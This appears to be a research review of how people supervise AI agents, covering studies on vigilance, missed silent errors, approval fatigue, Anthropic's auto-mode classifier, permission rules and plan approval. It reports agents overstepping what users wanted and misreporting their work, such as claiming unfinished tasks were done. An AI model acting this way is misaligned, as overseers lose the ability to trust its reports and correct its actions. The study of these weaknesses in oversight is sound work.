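There is less evidence about frustration at having to take part, because most of these systems let people ignore the controls. One DuetUI participant said its "forced sense of structure" took the joy out of casual browsing. Before building Sidecar, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, who said they wanted any help offered while they waited to be easy to ignore. One said their reaction to anything more insistent would be "don't tell me what to do".

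Pu and colleagues therefore designed Sidecar so that nothing popped up and users never had to respond. Users reported twice as much mental demand with Sidecar as without it, but their median frustration ratings differed by half a point (p = 0.877). With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in frustration. Still, its results suggest that people can find an agent more demanding without finding it more frustrating, at least when they are free to ignore what it offers.

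## What does it cost to watch an agent?

People can correct only the mistakes they notice, and noticing them takes time and attention. Even people who make the effort miss many. In one experiment, 36 people working with a coding agent fixed only 28 of 71 errors that had triggered no warning. When they missed an error, they were usually confident that the code was right.

### Why passive watching is hard

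In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. The machine takes over the routine work, but the operator still has to notice when something goes wrong. Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

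Taking over is also hard. An operator who runs a plant by hand builds a mental picture of it from the results of earlier predictions and decisions, not from raw readings. Bainbridge noted that these operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who has only been monitoring the plant and must suddenly take over has to act on minimal information. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, applies the argument to drivers who must take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

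Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of understanding in a 1995 experiment on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialized field, until it failed. Those who had relied heavily on the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

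The half-hour limit hardly matters if the agent finishes in two minutes, but the loss of understanding can begin at once. A traveller who books the Lisbon trip by hand knows which dates are in the form because they typed them. If they watch an agent do it instead, they have to compare the screen with their own plan at the right moment, with no sign that step 6 is the one to check.

A good agent can be harder to watch, because people stop checking when they rarely find anything wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had chosen to check less because the task was unimportant. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including one who found that an AI had cited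 a nonexistent article.

### Errors that set off no alarm

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran the experiment with 36 people. Each completed six short Python tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function and the participant decided whether to accept it. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

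One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants readily found the errors that failed the check. Most made some effort to find the silent errors, but many looked in the wrong place.

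| What participants did | Tasks with a silent error (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed an error without testing a specific risk, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its work or did something similarly general. In five others, they had the evidence but did not see what it meant. Similarly, asking the agent whether everything is in order would help the Lisbon traveller less than opening the reservation and reading the dates.

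People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they fixed the error.

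Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The researchers also looked for physical signs of careful checking, using smart glasses that tracked participants' gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all participants, the eyes came to rest about 147 times a minute in tasks where people fixed the error and 167 times in tasks where they did not. But among the 16 people with one success and one failure, the eyes came to rest about seven times a minute more often in the successful task, so gaze was not a reliable sign of good oversight. The watch measures did not distinguish successes from failures either, and the pulse readings from the glasses were too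 noisy to use.

Time was a clearer sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. When they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates the extra time needed to find the error.

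A visible failure may make people more alert to errors, but probably not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the warning wore off after a single success, though they call the evidence preliminary because the second group had only six people. The drop to 9% is another reason for doubt, because if the warning had merely worn off, people should have returned to the 39% they fixed before any warning. The six people, or the tasks they happened to get, may have been unusual.

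Success in fixing silent errors ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% is not a general rate. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. One participant said that a failed task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People at work get no such hint, so they may do worse, although they know their own projects and have more reason to care about the result.

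### Which records of an agent's actions help?

Many developers don't watch agents live at all, so they depend on the record an agent leaves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a web agent whose record lists every action alongside summaries and screenshots. People in the first experiment found this record long and repetitive.

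For the second experiment, the researchers made three shorter records by hand. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the records, and judged whether the answer was right. They could also consult the full record.

| Record | What it contains | Wrong answers people caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
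| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each record came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart of the Lisbon trip would show the agent searching for flights, choosing a hotel and paying, and those steps would look sensible even if it had booked the wrong week. A checklist with the line "Flight leaves on 14 May" would draw the user's attention to the date.

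People found it hard to connect the checklist's items to what the agent had done. They consulted the full record eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They ranked the full record best for checking an answer, but on average they liked it least.

In the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

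People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so there is no sign that the new interface helped them find more errors. The whole improvement came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers.

The new interface may have helped people catch the same number of wrong answers faster. When they caught one, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, but the study was too small to rule out chance. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

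The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements added to this false confidence. They based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. If a Lisbon agent wrongly recorded that it had entered 14 to 18 May, "correct dates" would still get a tick. Such a checklist can point people to the facts, but they still have to check those facts against the page.

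All of these judgements came after the agent had finished. After step 30, a better record would help the Lisbon traveller find the wrong dates sooner, but the agent would already have paid the fare.

### Watching the agent instead of the page

A person watching an agent live may follow its actions so closely that they overlook the rest of the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a test of how well people oversee agents on manipulative web pages. A dark pattern is a page design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box for sharing their data.

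The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and eight while watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. They could let the video run to show approval, pause it, or skip the rest to show disagreement.

People avoided more manipulation when they oversaw the agent. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show that people did better in 10, equally well in four and worse in two. The share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that falsely implied that users had to register. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one person could change a rate by nine percentage points.

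Some of this success was due to the agent. In tests without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers therefore had little to catch in those 11 tasks. In the other five, the share of overseers who avoided the manipulation ranged from 25% to 82%. Many also succeeded without identifying the trick. They abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

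Tang and colleagues call the narrowed focus attentional tunnelling. Some participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and others only at the tab it had opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A Lisbon traveller might check the price of the hotel the agent chose and miss a better one further down the page.

Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. This is weak evidence of tunnelling, because the gap is small and overseers have less chance to see a manipulation when the agent avoids it. The interviews are more persuasive because they describe what people failed to look at.

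The layout made watching the agent more work. As in many web agents, one panel showed the agent's plan and another its actions. Eight people described switching between the two, and they often missed actions that went by quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researcher whether that was right. Working out the agent's reasons left people with less attention for judging the page.

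### What people do with a one-minute wait

Many agents take a minute or two to finish a turn, which is too short for other serious work and too long to watch comfortably. Ten of the 12 daily users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents to catch errors. This sometimes helped, as when one user saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's running record hard to follow, and one said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it.

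Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, the side chat that lists an agent's unstated decisions, to make these waits more useful. In their test with 16 people, the median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Without Sidecar, participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, doing things like answering messages or shopping, compared with 13% when they had it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it.

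They also felt that their attention was less fragmented, with the median rating falling from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.018). But the same people reported higher mental demand.

Staying with the agent helped six participants spot a decision they did not want while it was still working. One of them said that without Sidecar, they first understood what the agent was doing when they saw the finished screen. However, Pu and colleagues did not count the errors people caught with and without Sidecar, so it is unclear how much the extra attention improved their corrections. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so that interest may fade after a few weeks. The logs also did not record whether people who stayed on the tab were looking at it, and one participant picked up a phone while keeping the agent on screen.

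Showing people a clock while they wait can change how the wait feels without improving their performance afterwards. Tan and Nov (2026), in *Counting the Wait*, interrupted 425 people for 10, 30 or 60 seconds in the middle of a picture-counting task. A countdown frustrated them more than a clock showing elapsed time, but the wait felt longer with no clock than with a countdown. None of this affected how well they did when the task resumed. Participants had no agent to supervise, so the experiment can't show whether a clock helps people return in time to catch an agent's mistake.

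### Progress updates or silence?

People might also need to watch an agent less if it told them what it had done. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken and on-screen updates with silence in a mock-up of a car. Forty-five people asked a voice assistant to do tasks such as finding a contact's address in an email, navigating there and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low.

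In the silent version, the assistant showed a message that it was planning, then nothing more until its final answer. In the other version, it announced its plan and each result, with an update about every five seconds. The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds, and each took the same time in both versions. Participants did half of them while keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

The updates made the assistant seem much faster. On the 45-second tasks, people rated its speed at 5.0 out of 7 with updates and 3.6 without them. With updates, they also trusted it slightly more and rated their task load about 4 points lower out of 100 (p = 0.034). Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the load to increase because the updates gave people more to listen to. The reduction came mainly from lower frustration, while mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly. One participant said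 the information was the same but "a complete dump is harder to absorb".

These results show that updates make waiting more pleasant, but not that they make people better overseers. The assistant followed a script with no errors to catch, and the researchers measured only ratings, not how well people steered. For the Lisbon traveller, an update such as "Searching flights for 4 to 8 May" would be more useful than the feeling of speed, because they could hear the mistake while looking at something else. "Searching flights" alone would be just as reassuring but would not reveal the mistake.

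In interviews, people wanted the assistant to report less as it proved reliable, and more again when a task was new, ambiguous or risky. Fewer reports would save attention, but people already check a reliable system less, and they would also have fewer chances to notice its occasional mistakes.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

People who don't want to wait for one agent can start another. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle, and the same arithmetic applies to software agents. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it at each intervention.

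fan-out ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose that an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and that each intervention takes 3. While the first agent works, the person has time to help four others, so they can handle five in total, a fan-out of 5 (12 ÷ 3 + 1). But someone returning to an agent must first remember what it was doing and find out what has changed. If this takes 2 minutes, each intervention lasts 5 minutes and fan-out drops to 3.4 (12 ÷ 5 + 1), which in practice means three agents.

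Even these numbers are upper limits, because they assume that the agents need help one after another at perfectly spaced intervals. Real agents will sometimes need help at the same time. If both times vary randomly around their averages, a standard queueing model gives the following results for five agents:

| | 3 minutes per intervention | 5 minutes per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the person is busy | 80% | 94% |
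| Agents waiting for attention, on average | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average wait before the person responds | 3.7 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

With the extra 2 minutes, the person hardly gets a break, and nearly two of the five agents are standing still at any moment.

The formula also assumes that the person knows when an agent needs help. An agent that enters the wrong dates keeps working, so its error is harder to notice than a robot that has stopped moving. To catch such errors, the person has to check agents that seem to be doing well, and this checking counts as interaction time. If each visit included another 5 minutes of checking, fan-out would fall to 2.2 (12 ÷ 10 + 1).

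There is little direct evidence on how well people supervise several agents at once. In their first experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked each of the 12 participants to run three tasks at the same time with Magentic-UI. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant who was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries believed the agent's record that the cart held three items, when it held only two.

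The hardest of the three tasks was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

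No participants did the same tasks one at a time for comparison, so the failures can't be blamed on multitasking alone. The agent made many mistakes, and people might have missed them even with only one task to supervise. Still, eight of the 12 participants said they would want to do other things while the agent ran, largely because it was slow.

The 2 minutes for regaining context are only an illustration, but people who use agents know the problem. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving a running agent differs from setting down a document, because the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any time. The user then has to keep both the new task and the agent in mind. "You're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere," one participant said. Four of the 16 participants mentioned running several agents at once, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track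 of them.

### Does supervising AI cause "brain fry"?

A long day of such checking might exhaust people, but hour-long laboratory sessions can't show this. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2026) reports a survey of fatigue in everyday work among 1,488 US workers at large companies. The article defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using AI tools excessively or monitoring them constantly. Intensive oversight was associated with this fatigue, and the fatigue with more errors, too many decisions and a stronger intention to quit.

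The link is plausible because people found agents hard to follow and felt scattered when they kept checking back. But the survey relied on workers' own reports, and someone who is already exhausted may remember both the checking and the mistakes as worse than they were.

The survey also doesn't establish that oversight causes fatigue, because it found only a correlation between them. Employers may give the most AI tools to people whose jobs were already demanding, or introduce the tools when a team is short-staffed. Those workers would report both more oversight and more fatigue, even if the oversight didn't tire them.

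The survey comes from BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. This gives BCG a commercial interest in the subject, so independent researchers should try to repeat the result.

The term also covers two kinds of fatigue. People may be tired from using AI for every part of their own work, or from checking the work of agents that run independently. Supervising fewer agents would reduce the second kind but might not reduce the first.

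## When should the agent stop and ask?

An agent that stops to ask at the right moments could spare its user from watching it. If it asks too often, the user tires and may approve its actions without reading them, but if it asks too late, it may have to redo a lot of work. A short calculation gives the best interval between checks, but only if users catch mistakes when the agent asks, and they often don't.

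### A simple timing model

Suppose that a task has n steps of t seconds each, and that the user spends c seconds checking the work after every k steps. The agent gets each step wrong with probability p. If the user catches every faulty block of k steps and the agent redoes the whole block, the average time to finish is:

expected time = (n ÷ k) × (kt + c) ÷ (1 − p)^k

Each attempt at a block takes kt seconds of work and c seconds of checking. The block is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p)^k attempts to get it right. The average total time is the time per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts and the number of blocks, n ÷ k.

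The table applies the formula to the Lisbon trip, with 30 steps of 20 seconds and 15 seconds for each check.

| When the user checks | Total time, 3% error rate | Time spent checking, 3% error rate | Total time, 0.3% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1,082 seconds | 464 seconds | 1,053 seconds |
| After every 5 steps | 804 seconds | 105 seconds | 700 seconds |
| After every 15 steps | 995 seconds | 47 seconds | 659 seconds |
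| Only at the end | 1,534 seconds | 37 seconds | 673 seconds |

At a 3% error rate per step, checking every five steps is fastest. Checking every step is slower because of the time spent on checks. Checking only at the end is slowest because a 30-step run has a 40% chance of having no errors, so the agent needs about two and a half attempts on average.

When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is close to √(c ÷ pt), which gives 5 steps at an error rate of 3% and about 16 at 0.3%. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, the user should therefore check it about a third as often. Timing also matters less with a reliable agent. At a 0.3% error rate, checking only at the end takes 14 seconds longer than checking every 15 steps.

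The fastest schedule may require more work from the user than a slower one. Someone who does other things while the agent runs may care only about the time spent checking, which is shortest with a single check at the end. But the model underestimates how long late checks take, because it assumes that reviewing 30 steps takes no longer than reviewing one.

It also assumes that the agent can redo anything. With a check every five steps, the Lisbon traveller would find the wrong dates after step 10, before the agent reserves the hotel at step 12. With a check every 15 steps, the agent would already have reserved the hotel for the wrong dates but wouldn't yet have paid the fare. With a check only at the end, the traveller would lose the fare. Even with a check every five steps, the traveller wouldn't see a mistake made at step 21 until step 25, one step after the payment. A regular schedule therefore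 needs an extra check just before any step that the agent can't undo.

### How people check, and a test of better timing

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, based a more detailed model on how people look for errors. They watched eight people review agents' work on five tasks each. One task was to book a New York hotel for 4 to 12 July, and the agent often chose the wrong dates. In one run, its list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the list would have missed the mistake.

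In 33 of the 40 trials, people went through the same four stages. They checked whether the result looked right, diagnosed the problem by searching for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. Seven of the eight people disliked being able to check only at the end. But one also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

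The model by Zhou and colleagues differs from the simple one in three ways. It includes the time the user spends searching for the first wrong step. The agent redoes only the work from that step onwards, not the whole block. Each step can also have its own error rate and duration, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. An algorithm places the checks by working backwards from the end of the task, choosing for each point the next check that minimizes the expected remaining time.

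In a simulated task of 16 steps, the algorithm put more checks around a group of error-prone steps. When every step had at least a 30% chance of failing, it put a check after nearly every one. When the chance was 1%, it put a single check at the end.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in a video game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds (p < 0.001).

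The checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5% to the time, because little work was left to save. Each check also took 38% less time than a check at the end, since people had fewer steps to review.

The simple model predicts that checking every three steps would cut the time by 47%, with roughly the values that Zhou and colleagues used for image editing (12 steps of 10 seconds, 10-second checks and a 9% error rate). The actual saving on that task was 7%. In the simple model, the agent repeats the entire run if a late check reveals an error, and it may fail again. In the test, participants found the planted error and the agent redid only what came after it.

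Even the 13.5% is probably higher than users would see in practice. The comparison appears to include only trials with a planted error. At the error rates in the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. The times may also include waiting that nobody experienced. Six four-minute trials would take about 25 minutes, but Zhou and colleagues report sessions of about 15.

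Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's checks, and 63% agreed that the checks lowered the cognitive burden. Participants compared them only with a single check at the end, so the test supports checking along the way but doesn't show that this schedule is better than a simpler one, such as a check every four steps.

People were also unreliable judges of when they needed to check. They expected to need few checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as adding groceries to a cart, but the agents often failed at these tasks.

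### What happens when users miss the error?

Both models assume that a user who checks the work will notice any errors. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, and the programmers described earlier fixed only 39% of errors that triggered no warning. The table below shows the simple model without this assumption, still with a 3% error rate and a check every five steps, except in the last row, which has no checks.

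| Share of faulty blocks the user catches | Runs that end without an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 804 seconds |
| Half | 62% | 742 seconds |
| 13.6% | 45% | 704 seconds |
| No checks | 40% | 600 seconds |

A user who catches 13.6% of faulty blocks spends about a minute and a half on checks and raises the chance of a correct result by only five percentage points. At that rate, it hardly matters whether checks come every three steps or every five.

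The 13.6% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do a coding task in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command in 143 cases. Auto mode, the automated check Anthropic built into Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

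Of the dangerous commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would therefore have stopped about half a percentage point more of them.

### Approval fatigue is only part of the problem

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in the session. Asking less often would probably help, but it would not make people good at judging the prompts they still receive.

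Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue might make frequent questions dangerous. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. A system that asked about all 125 actions in a set let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while a system that asked about only 64% of the actions let through 42%.

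That result follows from how the simulated reviewer is assumed to tire, so it is not evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers got worse as they saw more prompts, as Turan assumed. But they were far from perfect at the start, and a reviewer who already misses most errors has less room to get worse.

Approval prompts often give users little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code the script contains.

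A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and even careful users would do the same if only 3% of the requests were bad. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. People may click "allow" out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to keep working.

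The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because a plan appears once and describes the work in ordinary language. They may also have more reason to object, since a plan involves choices about the goal while most commands are routine. The difference shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it doesn't show that they spot bad plans better than bad commands.

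### Letting another model approve actions

In the automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project. For riskier actions, a separate model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and anything it flags goes through a slower check with more reasoning. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

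When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If it is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent stops and the user decides. The user therefore answers far fewer prompts, mostly when the agent is stuck.

The check did slightly worse on real cases than in the experiment with testers. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic tested in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In the Lisbon example, it might take "sort out my trip" as permission to buy a non-refundable ticket.

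Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

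Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The experiment was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, the dangerous commands could not harm them, and being paid to complete a task gave them a reason to keep clicking. Developers protecting their own files might do much better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, auto mode would still catch more than twice as many as those developers.

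Auto mode also usually replaces lax approval or none at all, rather than careful review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For those people, an automated check adds protection. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

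According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has replaced manual approval as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users can still switch to manual approval or make the agent always ask before using particular tools.

For someone who wants to correct an agent partway through, this change has a drawback that Anthropic's figures do not measure. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Typing "4 to 8 May" into a search form is none of these, so the check would probably allow it. An approval prompt at step 6 would at least give the traveller a chance to notice if the dates were wrong, and reviewing the work later can't always replace that chance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code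 it produces.

### Can people set the rules in advance?

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide beforehand what the agent may do. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, another had a model review the actions, and the third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

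The rules gave the weakest protection. The published figures imply that they stopped the agent from overreaching about 40% of the time, compared with 54% for automated review and 60% when people approved each action. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but they did not reliably save time once setup was included.

The main reason is that people rarely decided in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved much of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

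People who approved every action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, and at least as well as the automated check. They saw only 18 prompts about familiar things such as spending and deleting, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so they had reason to stay alert. A dangerous command is harder to notice among dozens of routine ones. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch. Even under these easier conditions, people who approved every action let through about 40% of the overreach.

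### Does it help to approve the plan first?

If people read plans more carefully than commands, an agent could ask the user to approve its plan once, before it starts. The user would then make one detailed decision instead of dozens of small ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan-level approval as one way to reduce fatigue, and some agents already use it.

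He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan or supervising its actions. They divided 248 people into four groups, which did one, the other, both or neither. The six tasks included exchanging currency, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. Three began with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older model, in a simulated environment.

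| The user's role | Tasks with a correct result | Currency exchange | Setting an alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Edits the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Supervises the actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Does both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Overall, involving people made no significant difference, because its effect depended on the task. In the currency task, one step of the plan contained two transactions, and the agent carried out only one. Splitting the step fixed this, but only people who could edit the plan could do that. In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary, which people could correct only by supervising its actions. In the alarm task, the plan was correct at first, and some people made it worse by editing it.

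Most people who could not edit the plans also trusted the flawed one (79% to 97%, depending on the task and group). People who could edit the plans were no better at judging whether to trust them. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." A 39% rejection rate in Claude Code may reflect closer reading, but people who read closely can still miss a flaw.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee a good result. Of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 ended wrongly, mostly because the agent filled in the wrong details or failed to produce a valid action. For the Lisbon trip, the user could approve a plan that includes "search for flights from 14 to 18 May", and the agent could still enter 4 to 8 May at step 6. A current agent would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, but the user would not find them by approving the plan.

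Editing the plan also raised users' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising the actions raised their effort. Both made users less confident in the stage they had worked on. He et al. conclude that supervising the actions brought more consistent benefits than editing the plan, but that how much users should be involved depends on the task.

When people did correct an action, they usually specified the action themselves (445 times) rather than giving the agent written feedback (254 times). This fits the earlier finding from spreadsheets that seeing what is wrong can be easier than describing the correction.

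### Stopping only when the user has a choice to make

An agent can also decide when to stop by looking for choices that depend on the user's preferences. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch what an agent is doing on screen. They first ran a week-long field study in which four people used an ordinary web agent. One participant asked it to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours tied for the lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others.

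The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the rest, the request had left something open, such as a travel date or a choice between equally cheap products. Peng and colleagues went over examples of these with the participants, who in 95% of cases had not realized that there was a choice. Users who don't know about a choice have no reason to interrupt, so only the agent can raise it.

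At each step, Morae checks whether several options fit the request or whether the request is incomplete. If the user has a real choice to make, Morae gathers any information they still need to decide, then pauses and presents the options. For the sparkling water, it sorts the products by price, then shows how the ones tied for cheapest differ in flavour and rating. Asking at the start would have been useless, because nobody yet knew there would be a tie.

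Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. On those tasks, Morae stopped at exactly the right step about 66% of the time, compared with 51% for OpenAI's Operator. About 40% of each agent's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. Looking harder for choices can get in the way when there are none, as Morae correctly finished only 45% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with 55% for Operator.

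Morae checks only for a choice that is visible on the page or missing from the request. This is a narrower task than predicting when people would step in, which the model described earlier was meant to do.

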